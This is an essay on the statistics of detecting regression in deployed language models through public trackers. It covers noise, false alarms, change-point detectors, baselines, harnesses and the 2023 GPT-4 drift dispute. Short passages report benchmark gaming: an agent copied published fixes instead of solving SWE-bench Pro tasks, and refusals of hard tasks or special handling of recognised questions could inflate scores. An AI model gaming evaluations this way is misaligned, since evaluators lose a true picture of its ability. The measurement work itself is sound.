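Two panels can have the same 60% accuracy but very different noise. If the model has a 60% chance of getting each question right, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.24. If it always gets the same 60% of the questions right and the rest wrong, the average is 0 and the score never changes. The standard formula gives 0.24 in both cases, which is correct only in the first.

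Most panels lie between these extremes. Wang found that difficulty on many benchmarks roughly follows a U-shaped curve, the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, with most questions either very easy or very hard for a given model. Under that distribution, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is half of p(1 − p), so the variance of the difference between two runs is about p(1 − p)/N, the same as the standard formula gives for one run.

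LiveNerf's results fit this rule well. If each of its 78 questions gets one answer a day, a ten-day window has 780 answers. At 58.4% accuracy, the rule predicts a standard error of 1.77 points for the difference between two windows, and NinjaHawk reports 1.8.

A tracker can also estimate the noise from the share of answers that flip between two runs. When the model hasn't changed, the expected share is twice the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The table applies this to a 50-question panel at 60%.

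| Kind of panel | Answers that flip | Standard error of one run (points) | False alarms, exact baseline | False alarms, one-run baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance on every question | 48% | 6.9 | 19% | 26% |
| Wang's typical curve | 24% | 4.9 | 11% | 18% |
| Mostly stable questions | 10% | 3.2 | 3% | 8% |

Measuring the noise takes several launch-day runs. Wang recommends calculating the variance across runs separately for each question and then averaging. If a tracker runs 100 questions five times, the five total scores are too few to estimate their spread well. In Wang's simulation of this case, the variance of the estimate based on total scores was about 500 times that of the estimate based on per-question variances.

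*Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against lowering the model's temperature to reduce noise. At temperature zero, the model may always get a question right that it would otherwise get right 70% of the time. If that rate later falls to 55%, the temperature-zero answer may stay the same, and the tracker would record no decline.

The question-by-question formula assumes that the model's mistakes on different questions are independent, so it leaves out problems that spoil many answers in one run, such as a slow server or a faulty marking program. The true noise can therefore exceed even the "upper limit". According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that standard errors reported in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. An error of that size would raise an intended false-alarm rate of 5% to between 16 and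 26%. Some of the missing noise may come from the choice of prompt or automated marker, which a tracker keeps fixed, so a tracker could underestimate its noise by less.

The paper's method includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to check that the instrument finds no difference. A tracker can do the same kind of test at launch by running its panel on several days and counting how often its own rule raises the alarm.

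### Two results in a row

Nerf Bench declares a change only after two consecutive results outside the band. If the baseline is exact and the runs are independent, the chance that two given runs both raise a false alarm is the square of the single-run rate. With 50 questions, the chance falls from 19% for one run to 3.7% for two.

The average wait shows the saving more clearly. If each run has probability q of falling below the threshold, it takes 1/q runs on average to get one such result and (1 + q)/q² runs to get two in a row. The table assumes the upper-limit noise and an exact baseline.

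| True change | 50 questions: one result | 50 questions: two in a row | 1,000 questions: one result | 1,000 questions: two in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 runs | 32 runs | over 18,000 runs | hundreds of millions |
| 3-point fall | 3 | 12 | 36 | about 1,340 |
| 6-point fall | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 9-point fall | 1.5 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The rule adds about one run to the time needed to flag a severe decline, but it can delay flagging far longer when the fall is smaller than the band. A daily tracker with 1,000 questions would take more than three and a half years, on average, to flag a 3-point fall.

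This disadvantage comes mostly from requiring a second result without narrowing the band. Factories have long used control charts, which plot repeated measurements and raise an alarm when one falls outside set limits. A standard chart has limits three standard errors either side of the target, and about one in 370 measurements of an unchanged process falls outside them. Antzoulakos and Rakitzis (2010), in *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications*, calculated that a chart requiring two results in a row outside the same limit can narrow its limits to 1.781 standard errors and keep the same average wait for a false alarm.

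With those narrower limits, the two-in-a-row chart detects small changes faster. It takes 26 measurements on average to detect a shift of one standard error, compared with 44 for the standard chart. It is slightly slower to detect a shift of three standard errors, taking 2.4 measurements instead of 2.0.

On the 1,000-question panel, 1.781 standard errors is about 2.8 points, or 4.6 percent of the launch score. A tracker that required two results more than 2.8 points below the launch score would detect a 3-point fall in about five runs instead of 1,340. It would raise a false alarm roughly once in two years of daily testing.

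Adding more rules makes false alarms more frequent. Antzoulakos and Rakitzis note that when a factory adds a well-known set of supplementary rules to the standard control chart, the average wait for a false alarm drops from 370 measurements to about 95.

### When both results share an unlucky baseline

Squaring the false-alarm rate gives the wrong probability of two false alarms if the baseline came from one run. Every later result is compared with the same launch score, so if that score was high by chance, all of them look worse.

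An unchanged model with a 60% chance on every question of the 50-question panel will get 34 or more right in about one launch run in six. A launch score of 34, or 68%, puts the lower edge of the band at 61.2%, above the model's true accuracy. About 55% of later runs will then fall below the band, and two in a row will do so after about five runs on average. Requiring a second low score to confirm the first gives little protection here, because it doesn't check the launch score, which is where the error is.

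The launch score can also be too low by chance. About one launch run in six will produce 26 or fewer right answers, which puts the edge of the band at 46.8% or lower. If the model's true accuracy then drops to 54%, at most about 16% of its runs will trigger the alarm.

Averaged over all possible launch scores, a single later run gives a false alarm 26% of the time, and any two later runs both give one about 12% of the time. If false alarms were independent, both runs would give one only 7% of the time. After one false alarm, the next run has a 46% chance of giving another.

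Statisticians who study factories know this problem well. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, explain that limits estimated from a reference sample vary randomly with the sample, and that every later observation is compared with those same limits. The average false-alarm rate across charts can therefore be acceptable even when many individual charts do much worse. They suggest a stricter guarantee, such as a 90% chance that the chart in use will average at least a stated number of runs before a false alarm.

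Wider limits also help, but they can delay detection. *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) found that very early false alarms were more likely with a smaller reference sample, and that widening the limits to compensate made the chart slower to detect real changes.

Even with a perfect baseline, consecutive results may resemble each other. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory's temperature readings. If the readings had been independent, the probability of two consecutive false alarms would have been about 7 in a million. They were not independent, and standard charts would have stopped production far too often, even with a rule requiring two alarms in a row. A hosted model could also trigger two consecutive false alarms if a temporary server fault lasted for two daily runs.

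### The same percentage at different launch scores

Ten percent of the launch score is 9.5 points for a model that launched at 95% and only 2 points for one that launched at 20%. The noise doesn't shrink in the same proportion. Measured in standard errors, the distance from the launch score to the alarm is at least

0.1 × √(N × p/(1 − p))

This grows with the odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p), which are 19 at 95% accuracy and 0.25 at 20%. The table shows the result for 200 questions, assuming that the baseline is known exactly and the noise is at its upper limit.

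| Launch accuracy | Fall needed for an alarm (points) | Standard error of one run (points) | False alarms per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 2.8 | 24% |
| 40% | 4 | 3.5 | 12% |
| 60% | 6 | 3.5 | 4% |
| 80% | 8 | 2.8 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 1.5 | practically none |

The model at 20% needs to lose only four of its 40 right answers to reach the threshold. On a shared chart, models with low launch scores would look less stable than models with high ones, even if none of them had changed.

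To cut false alarms to 5% of runs, the tracker would need about 1,080 questions for the model scoring 20% and 180 for a model scoring 60%. It could instead use harder questions for stronger models so that all models start at a similar score, but a 10 percent fall would then mean different things on different panels.

### The same change on different questions

Kübler and colleagues showed with arithmetic that removing stable questions makes a fall look larger. LiveNerf, for example, uses 78 questions from an original set of 2,336. Its minimum detectable effect on those 78 is 6.6 points, or about five right answers. If results on the other questions did not change, losing those five answers would lower the score on the full set by only 0.2 points.

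A 6.6-point fall from the panel's launch score of 58.4% is a relative drop of 11 percent, which would be outside Nerf Bench's band. Losing the same number of correct answers on the full set, which started at about 93%, would be a relative drop of 0.2 percent.

In a more extreme case, a model might suddenly get all 78 panel questions wrong. Its panel score would drop to zero, but its score on the full set would fall by about 2 points, or 2 percent, well inside a 10 percent band.

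The score on the full set would fall further if the damage reached questions outside the panel. Either way, saying that a model "fell by 10 percent" means little unless readers know how the tester chose the questions.

### A year of daily checks

A false-alarm rate that sounds low for one comparison can produce many false alarms over a year. Ten models tested daily give 3,650 comparisons. The table shows the expected number of false alarms if no model changes. It assumes exact baselines and independent runs. For the 10 percent band, it also assumes a launch accuracy of 60% and the upper-limit noise.

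| Rule | Alarm after one result | Alarm after two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent band, 50 questions | about 700 | about 110 |
| 10 percent band, 200 questions | about 150 | 6 |
| 10 percent band, 1,000 questions | 0.2 | practically none |
| Statistical test, 5% false alarms | about 180 | 9 |
| Statistical test, 1% false alarms | 37 | 0.4 |

A project that publishes only its alarms could fill a news feed with them even if no model had got worse. Readers therefore need to know how many comparisons the project made, including those that raised no alarm.

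False alarms are a greater problem for hourly monitors. Chauvin and colleagues made roughly 375,000 hourly checks and reported 37 suspected changes. With the false-alarm rate of a standard factory control chart, 0.27% per check, they would have had about a thousand false alarms.

The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable risk among the comparisons. To keep the chance of at least one false alarm in a year below 5%, a tracker of ten models can allow each daily comparison a risk of 0.05/3,650, or about 1 in 73,000. The threshold must then be 4.2 standard errors below the baseline instead of 1.645. Keeping the same threshold in points requires about 6.5 times as many questions.

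Another approach is to let evidence build up from day to day. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats monitoring a deployed model as change-point detection, which means finding when a series of measurements begins to follow a different pattern. The monitor updates a running statistic after each result, and stops and raises an alarm when that statistic exceeds a level b. A higher b gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

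One such statistic is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. For a tracker that wants to find a 3-point fall, it could work like this:

1. Start the total at zero.
2. After each run, add the number of points by which the score is below the baseline, then subtract 1.5, half of the fall the tracker is looking for.
3. If the total is negative, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total exceeds 4.

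Suppose the baseline is 60% and the next three scores are 57%, 58% and 56%. The total rises from 1.5 to 2 to 4.5, and the alarm sounds on the third run. It sounds even though only one score is more than 3 points below the baseline and all three are within the 10 percent band.

On the 1,000-question panel, this rule would catch a 3-point fall after three or four runs on average and raise a false alarm about once in two years of daily testing. A single-result threshold with the same false alarm rate would take about seven runs to catch the same fall. These figures are approximate and assume independent runs and an exact baseline. A baseline that is 2 points too high would add about half a point to the total every day, even if the model never changed.

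Methods with a strict guarantee against false alarms tend to be slower to detect a decline. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a test that kept false alarms below a 15% target at every step. In one experiment, the researchers gradually made a model's questions harder from step 200. The error rate passed the allowed level at step 280, and the test raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for an earlier method.

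### How many questions a threshold needs

The formula for the minimum detectable effect can be turned round to give the size of the panel. Let Δ be the smallest fall the tracker wants to catch, as a fraction (6 points is 0.06), f the share of answers that flip when the model hasn't changed, and N the number of questions. With 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of detection,

Δ = (1.645 + 0.84) × √(f/N), which rearranges to N = 6.2 × f/Δ²

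In *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, Zhuang, Li and Fan give nearly the same formula for testers of quantized models and propose that testers commit to it before running the benchmark. Their version tests for a change in either direction, so it uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 and requires more questions.

For a model that launches at 60%, the formula gives these panel sizes:

| Real fall to catch | In points | Where the alarm must be set | Questions if 10% of answers flip | If 24% flip | If 48% flip |
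|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.2 | 1.3 percent | 4,300 | 10,300 | 20,600 |
| 5 percent | 3 | 3.3 percent | 690 | 1,650 | 3,300 |
| 10 percent | 6 | 6.6 percent | 170 | 410 | 820 |

The alarm has to be set at about two-thirds of the fall it is meant to catch. If it is set at 10 percent and the only aim is to limit false alarms, the benchmark needs fewer than half as many questions (180 instead of 410 in the middle column), but the alarm will miss half of the real 10 percent falls.

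Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% multiplies all these numbers by 1.6. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% across a year of daily tests on ten models multiplies them by about 4.

Repeated answers can replace some new questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example with 198 questions, where collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. The reduction is larger for a tracker that makes claims only about its own panel, because the noise from the choice of questions no longer counts. Without that noise, the same formula gives a drop from 11.5 points to 3.6.

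At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens, an answer of 588 tokens, the median in LiveNerf's first window, costs about 1.2 cents. Testing daily for 10 percent falls, with 410 questions per run, would cost about $5 a day or $1,800 a year for output alone. Testing for 2 percent falls, with 10,300 questions per run, would cost about $120 a day or $44,000 a year. A volunteer could perhaps afford the first, but probably not the second.

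### Setting the threshold from the costs of each error

A public tracker and a company that uses the model in its product have no reason to use the same threshold. The company might respond to an alarm by spending an afternoon on its own tests, whereas the tracker may lose its readers' trust if it wrongly accuses a provider.

To choose one, a tester can estimate three things: the probability π that the model has got worse by an amount Δ, the cost F of a false alarm, and the cost M of a missed change. The expected cost of a comparison is

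(1 − π) × F × (chance of a false alarm) + π × M × (chance of a missed change)

If s is the standard error of the difference, and the noise follows a normal curve, the cheapest threshold is

threshold = Δ/2 + (s²/Δ) × ln[(1 − π)F/(πM)]

The first term is halfway between no change and the decline that matters. The second term raises the threshold if false alarms are harmful or real declines are rare, and lowers it if missing a decline would be very harmful.

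Suppose the model scores 60% at launch, a 6-point fall matters, and such a fall has happened in one in a hundred comparisons. A company loses $500 in staff time from a false alarm and $20,000 from a missed change. The operator of a public tracker considers a false accusation ten times as bad as a missed change. All these figures are invented, and the table assumes that 24% of answers flip.

| Questions | Company's threshold | Public tracker's threshold |
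|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.8 points (8 percent) | 16.8 points (28 percent) |
| 1,000 | 3.4 points (6 percent) | 5.8 points (10 percent) |
| 10,000 | 3.0 points (5 percent) | 3.3 points (5 percent) |

With 1,000 questions, a 10 percent threshold is about right for the public tracker, though it would miss 44% of 6-point falls. With 200 questions, the tracker would require such a large measured fall that it would almost never detect a 6-point one, and adding questions would help more than adjusting the threshold. With 10,000 questions, the evidence is usually so clear that the relative harm of false alarms and missed falls hardly affects the answer.

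The harm from a missed change also depends on how often the tracker tests. A daily tracker that misses a decline today can catch it tomorrow, so M should measure the harm from a day's delay rather than from never detecting the decline. But false alarms accumulate as the tests are repeated.

The estimates behind such a calculation are usually uncertain. Jiang and Yang review factory studies that choose control limits and testing schedules to minimize cost, and find that the studies' results depend on the costs and error models the researchers supplied. None of the studies accounted for uncertainty in these inputs when choosing a policy and then tested that policy in a working factory. A tester can at least recalculate the threshold with F ten times larger and ten times smaller. In the 1,000-question example, each change moves the threshold by about 0.9 points.

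A tracker can also set different thresholds for different responses to an alarm. Xie lists recalibration, an audit, human review and switching off a feature as possible responses, and their costs differ widely. A 3-point fall might justify a larger run costing a few dollars, while a public announcement would require a stricter test of the new answers. That test should exclude the run that raised the first alarm, because the tracker selected that run for its low score, which was probably due partly to bad luck.

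## Which baseline to use, and how to keep the test itself unchanged

Nerf Bench and LiveNerf compare a model's scores with its scores at launch, while ModelRegression compares them with scores from recent weeks. These baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about the same scores. The launch baseline suits someone who bought access because of launch reviews and wants to know whether the model is still as good as it was then, while the recent baseline suits someone whose software broke on Tuesday and who wants to know what has changed since Monday.

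### Measuring from launch

A launch baseline records the performance of the model that reviewers tested and customers paid for. It also stays fixed, so it doesn't absorb a slow decline. If a model loses a tenth of a point a day, no single week looks noticeably bad, but the score keeps falling further below its launch level.

The launch score may be a poor measurement, though. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the programming tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified, using three models and two harnesses. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. A tracker that runs its benchmark only once on launch day can't tell whether that score is unusually high or low for the model.

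Launch day can also be unusual, because servers may be overloaded and early bugs may still be present. For example, the instruction to be less wordy that hurt coding for four days in April 2026 took effect on the day Claude Opus 4.7 launched, according to AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*. A launch-day baseline taken through Claude Code would probably have been too low. If the instruction lowered the score by 5 points (an invented figure), then after it was removed the model could have lost 5 points for some other reason and appeared unchanged.

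Some launch settings are temporary, or at least easy to change. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 before its release. On about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, Anthropic's safeguards intervened and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Artificial Analysis counted those answers in Fable 5's score. If Anthropic later adjusts the safeguards, a score measured this way can change even though both models are the same as before.

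### One launch run or ten days

Averaging several days of launch scores reduces the noise in the baseline and dilutes the effect of a short fault. But a long baseline, like LiveNerf's, can include the start of a decline. The table assumes that one day's score has a standard error of 4 points, about the same as LiveNerf's, and that the tracker compares its baseline with a later ten-day window.

| Length of baseline | Fall needed for 99% confidence (points) | Error in baseline if a launch fault costs 5 points for four days | Error in baseline if the model permanently loses 5 points on day 8 |
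|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10.8 | 5 too low | none |
| 3 days | 6.8 | 5 too low | none |
| 10 days | 4.6 | 2 too low | 1.5 too low |
| 30 days | 3.8 | 0.7 too low | 3.8 too low |

With this much noise, a ten-day baseline is a reasonable compromise. A tracker could get the same precision at the same cost by running its panel ten times on launch day, but any problem that day would affect all ten runs.

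The tester also needs a rule, written beforehand, for leaving out days with a known fault. Dropping the four bad days from an Opus 4.7 baseline would be fair if the rule relied on Anthropic's announcement. Dropping days because their scores look low raises the baseline and makes a later finding of regression more likely.

### When the baseline follows the model down

A rolling baseline no longer includes launch faults after a few weeks, and it also works for a tracker that started after launch. According to Starlog, ModelRegression compares the average of the last seven days with the average of the 30 days before them.

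Suppose a model starts at 80% and loses 0.1 points a day. The midpoints of ModelRegression's two windows are 18.5 days apart, so, ignoring noise, the recent average is always 1.85 points below the earlier one. After 200 days the model is at 60% and has lost a quarter of its launch score, but the gap is only 3 percent of the rolling baseline. That doesn't trigger even the mildest alarm, which requires more than 5 percent. With a launch baseline, the model's score would have been more than 10 percent below the baseline after 80 days.

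LLM Weather Report's *About & Methodology* describes a tracker with an even more recent baseline. The tracker, built by Harper Reed at 2389 Research, runs six times a day and compares each run only with the one before. It asks seven deliberately easy questions, twice each. If a model starts to fail an arithmetic problem, the site reports a regression once. If the model fails again in the next run, the site counts it as stable on that question because the result hasn't changed since the previous run.

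### AI Stupid Level's detectors

AI Stupid Level, a tracker founded by Ionut Adrian Visan, has run benchmarks since August 2025. It tests coding every four hours, and reasoning and tool use once a day. For each model, a separate detector for each of these three suites compares the day's median score with the average of all daily medians since its last reset. This baseline moves, but more slowly than a 30-day window because it keeps the old scores.

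The method is the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM. AI Stupid Level's *How we test AI models and detect drift* publishes the rule and its constants, which work like this on a scale of 0 to 100:

1. Collect ten daily medians. Until then the detector can't raise an alarm.
2. Each day, take the running average, subtract the day's median, then subtract a tolerance of 1 point. Add the result to a running total, *m*.
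3. Subtract the lowest value that *m* has reached so far.
4. Raise the alarm if the result is above 30. Tool-use scores are noisier, so there the result must stay above 50 for three days in a row.
5. After an alarm, clear the history and start again.

In symbols, with *x*ₜ as the day's median and *a*ₜ as the running average, the rule for coding and reasoning is

*m*ₜ = *m*ₜ₋₁ + (*a*ₜ − *x*ₜ − 1), with an alarm when *m*ₜ − min(*m*) > 30

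Suppose a model scores 90 for ten days and then drops to 80 for good.

| Day | Median | Running average | Added to *m* | *m* minus its lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 11 | 80 | 89.1 | +8.1 | 8.1 |
| 12 | 80 | 88.3 | +7.3 | 15.4 |
| 13 | 80 | 87.7 | +6.7 | 22.1 |
| 14 | 80 | 87.1 | +6.1 | 28.3 |
| 15 | 80 | 86.7 | +5.7 | 33.9 |

The alarm sounds on day 15, the fifth day of low scores. The amount added to the total each day shrinks because the low scores pull the average down. If the score had returned to 90 on day 12, the total would have started to fall and the alarm would not have sounded. AI Stupid Level says the detectors ignore a one-day dip of any size, but under the published formula a single day 35 points below a ten-day average would set off the alarm.

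An hourly "canary" test checks for sudden collapses by sending the model two fixed questions and comparing its scores over the last 6 and 24 hours with those from the preceding week. It reports an incident if the score has fallen by at least 12 points and p is below 0.01, and ends the incident when the gap closes. The gap can close because the model has recovered or because the preceding week has filled up with low scores. After a permanent 20-point loss, the gap would shrink to less than 12 points in about four days.

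AI Stupid Level tested the slower detectors by simulation. When daily scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the detectors caught a lasting 3-point fall within 30 days 88% of the time, typically after 15 days. Each detector raised a false alarm about once every 4,400 days. AI Stupid Level expects them to miss lasting falls of about 2 points or less.

According to AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring*, all 75 detectors (three for each of 25 models) had enough history to raise an alarm on 8 November 2026, and none had fired. This is good evidence that no model had suffered a large, lasting fall on these tests in the preceding weeks, but weaker evidence that the models were still as good as at launch.

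AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5* shows why. The site has tracked that model since 25 July, the day after its release, but on 13 November the detectors held only 50 to 52 days of history, so their baseline began in late September, when the tests changed. Until 23 September, the tool-use suite had returned each tool's results as ordinary chat text, and some models called the tool again as though it had never run. The site fixed this and, that same month, retired eight coding tasks that almost every model passed. Changing a suite restarts its detectors, so a tracker can lose its launch baseline by improving a test.

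Without restarts, the detectors would handle the slow decline fairly well. A model losing 0.1 points a day would trigger an alarm on day 56, when it had lost 5.5 points. If the tests changed every 50 days and the detector restarted each time, the alarm would never go off, and the model would lose 36 points in a year. A tracker can avoid this by also keeping the launch score on a small panel that it never changes. The rolling detector would date recent changes, and the fixed panel would show how far the model had moved from its launch score.

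### When the test has to change

A test can also break without anyone changing it. For example, a coding task that installs software from the internet may become impossible when that software is updated, and the model will seem to have got worse. In May 2026 the Terminal-Bench team revised 28 tasks in its command-line benchmark. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that pass rates rose most on tasks that models had been failing because of drift, unsuitable computing resources or faulty specifications. Snorkel AI compared scores before and after the revision for 14 combinations of model and harness, and the largest gain was 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. If a tracker had switched to the revised version without saying so, that gain would have looked like an improvement in the model.

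Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers to show whether old results can still be used. If the first number changes, testers must run the tasks again, for instance because the instructions or time limits are different. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the saved answers. If the third changes, the old scores are still valid.

The launch version of a hosted model may no longer exist, so testers can't always rerun it. They can instead run the old and new panels side by side for a week or two and use the overlap to link the two series, though the link adds noise. Marking answers again is easier, provided the testers saved the raw answers.

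Saved answers also help when another language model does the marking. Starlog points out that if Claude Sonnet, which marks ModelRegression's answers, got worse, every later score would shift. LLM Weather Report uses a majority vote of three models but acknowledges that the three could drift together. A tracker can guard against this by having the same marker grade the launch answers and the new answers on the same day, so that any change in the marker affects both.

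Tasks can also drop out of the panel. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. AI Stupid Level leaves out tasks that a model refuses, and these tend to be the hard ones. A model that begins to refuse hard tasks could therefore score higher, unless the tracker compares only tasks that the model attempted in both runs.

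### Computing resources and time of day

A coding agent installs and runs programs, so it can fail because the tester's computer has too little memory. The computer hardly matters when a model is only answering exam questions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) measured how much computing resources affect a coding agent's results by running Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six resource levels, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time.

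At the strictest level, the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended allowance, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the allowance reduced this to 2.1% but left the model's score about the same, since most of the attempts this saved from errors would have failed anyway. Removing the limit raised the score by 6 points over the strictest level. The model could then succeed with wasteful methods, such as installing a full set of data-science tools for a problem that a short program could solve. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, a fivefold increase in the allowance raised the score by only 1.54 points.

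For a model that launched at 60%, a 10 percent band is 6 points wide. Moving the test from a machine with generous resource limits to one with strict limits could therefore produce a reported regression even if the model hasn't changed. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups match. Keeping the same machine avoids most of the problem, but a harness update that uses more memory can still exceed the old limit.

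Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but they did not measure the effect formally. Running at the same hour every day, as ModelRegression does at 3 a.m. Eastern time, makes the results comparable but misses the American working day, when many people are using the model. AI Stupid Level spreads its coding runs over 24 hours but then takes the median, so one bad run in six would barely change the result. Detecting problems that occur at busy times requires comparing the same hours on different days.

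### A frozen harness or the newest one

LiveNerf tests through one fixed version of Claude Code, which shows whether the provider's service has changed for a customer whose own software has stayed the same. MarginLab, which runs programming tasks every day, always uses the latest release, according to qwesr123's summary, *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. That shows whether a customer who installs every update is getting worse results. Running both versions on the same days would help show whether a fault lies in the service or in Claude Code.

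| Frozen harness | Newest harness | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The model, its servers or settings that the provider controls |
| Steady | Falls | The harness update |
| Falls | Steady | An old harness that no longer suits the service |
| Steady | Steady | No change large enough to detect |

This doubles the cost. Freezing the harness also doesn't keep everything constant. Epoch AI warns that some coding tools set or vary reasoning effort in ways that an evaluator can't inspect or correct.

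A tracker can use either the API or a subscription, but switching partway through also breaks the comparison with launch. LLM Weather Report sends its questions straight to the API so that a broken harness can't affect the scores. MarginLab uses a subscription, partly because of the price. Its developer said on Hacker News that 50 tasks a day would cost about $100 to $150 through the API, or $3,000 to $4,500 a month, compared with $200 for the subscription. The subscription is also closer to what most Claude Code users experience.

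### Private and public questions

AI Stupid Level used to publish everything, as Nistor (2025) reported in *Open source tool measures the stupidity level of AI models*. It now keeps its tasks and scoring code private, on the grounds that providers optimized against the tasks when they were public. It names no provider, but public test questions certainly do find their way into training. In a correction to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic said that it had trained the model on the public test questions of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1 as well as the training questions. (The scores it reported came from a separate set that it had not trained on.)

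Memorized answers matter less for a tracker than for a leaderboard. If a model learned the answers before release, that raises its launch score and its later scores equally while the weights stay the same. But a memorized question is useless for detecting a small decline, because the model will keep getting it right. A provider that updates the weights may also have trained on the panel since launch, or it could recognize the questions and give them special treatment.

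Coding agents can also look up public answers during the test. Cursor, which makes a code editor, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the published fix, instead of working it out, in 63% of the model's successes on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor blocked access to the projects' histories and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If a tracker leaves this access open, a model could get worse at programming and still pass the test.

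When a benchmark's questions and code are public, other people can find mistakes in them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark MarginLab uses, are broken. In January 2026, while AI Stupid Level's code was still open, the programmer lmmx had Claude Code review it and published the result as *How AI Stupid Meter Detects LLM Degradation*. The review found that the Page-Hinkley detector used at the time did not accumulate evidence. It added each new value to the running total and then subtracted the previous total, so only the latest value counted. AI Stupid Level now describes a correct version, but outsiders can't inspect the code that runs it.

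They can rebuild the detector from the published constants and run the hidden tasks with their own API keys. These checks would expose an invented score but not a faulty task or a marking error, because the same code marks both runs. AI Stupid Level also withholds some calibration details, as well as the tasks and hidden tests, according to its *Measuring change. Informing decisions* (2026).

A tracker with a limited lifetime could do better by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its panel on launch day and the questions themselves when tracking ends. The fingerprint would change if anyone altered a single character, so readers could confirm that the panel had stayed the same, then check the questions and the marking for errors. However, the tracker would need a new panel for the next model.

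## Whether a lower score means a less capable model

Anyone who tracks a model with an unchanged test can attribute a lasting fall in score to the provider, but still can't tell whether the model has lost an ability or just stopped using it. Researchers argued over this in summer 2023, when many users were already convinced that OpenAI's GPT-4 had got worse.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, compared the March and June versions of both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. OpenAI still offered these versions through its API, so the researchers could ask each one the same questions. The first version of the paper covered mathematics, sensitive questions, code writing and visual puzzles.

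In the mathematics test, they asked the models whether numbers such as 17077 are prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Some readers took this as proof of their suspicions. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* noted headlines about whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Zou told the magazine that it was very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

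Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, found that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They then tried 500 composite numbers, which have factors other than 1 and themselves. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly every number prime, and the June version called nearly every number composite. In most cases, both versions guessed without doing the divisions needed to check, whether or not they had listed the possible factors first.

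Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the coding test. It checked whether the model's whole reply would run as code. The June version had started adding other text around its code, so a correct solution could count as a failure.

No choice of threshold would have prevented the misreading of the prime-number result. The fall from 97.6% to 2.4% on 500 questions is far outside any fixed band, and McNemar's test would give a p-value of practically zero, because the answers really had changed. But the right answer to every question was "yes", so the scores can't show whether the model recognized primes or just tended to answer "yes".

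Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers and several new tasks. In the revised study, GPT-4's accuracy on an even mix of primes and composites fell from 84% to 51%. The table shows how much GPT-4's results depended on the questions and the prompt. Its first two rows give the results for primes and composites separately.

| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
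| Composites only | 70% | 99.8% |
| Even mix, told to think step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Even mix, no such instruction | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Happy numbers, told to think step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Happy numbers, no such instruction | 27.0% | 32.0% |

GPT-4 had to count the "happy" numbers in each of 500 short ranges, with an instruction to think step by step. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. The March version worked through the steps and wrote about 2,160 characters per answer, but the June version did not follow the instruction and wrote 10. Without the instruction, the June version did no worse than the March one.

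So most of the fall came from a change in how the model responded when told to reason. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and behavior, in which a model may have a capability that it doesn't show in response to a given prompt. They were also right that the original prime-number test could not show a loss of capability.

But they went too far in calling all the versions "equally awful" at the task. They had left out the easy composites, those with a factor below 30. The revised study included numbers such as 16450, which is obviously even, and the March version got 70% of the composites right and recognized nearly all the primes. It could do easy divisibility checks, but the June version, given the same prompt, showed no sign of doing them.

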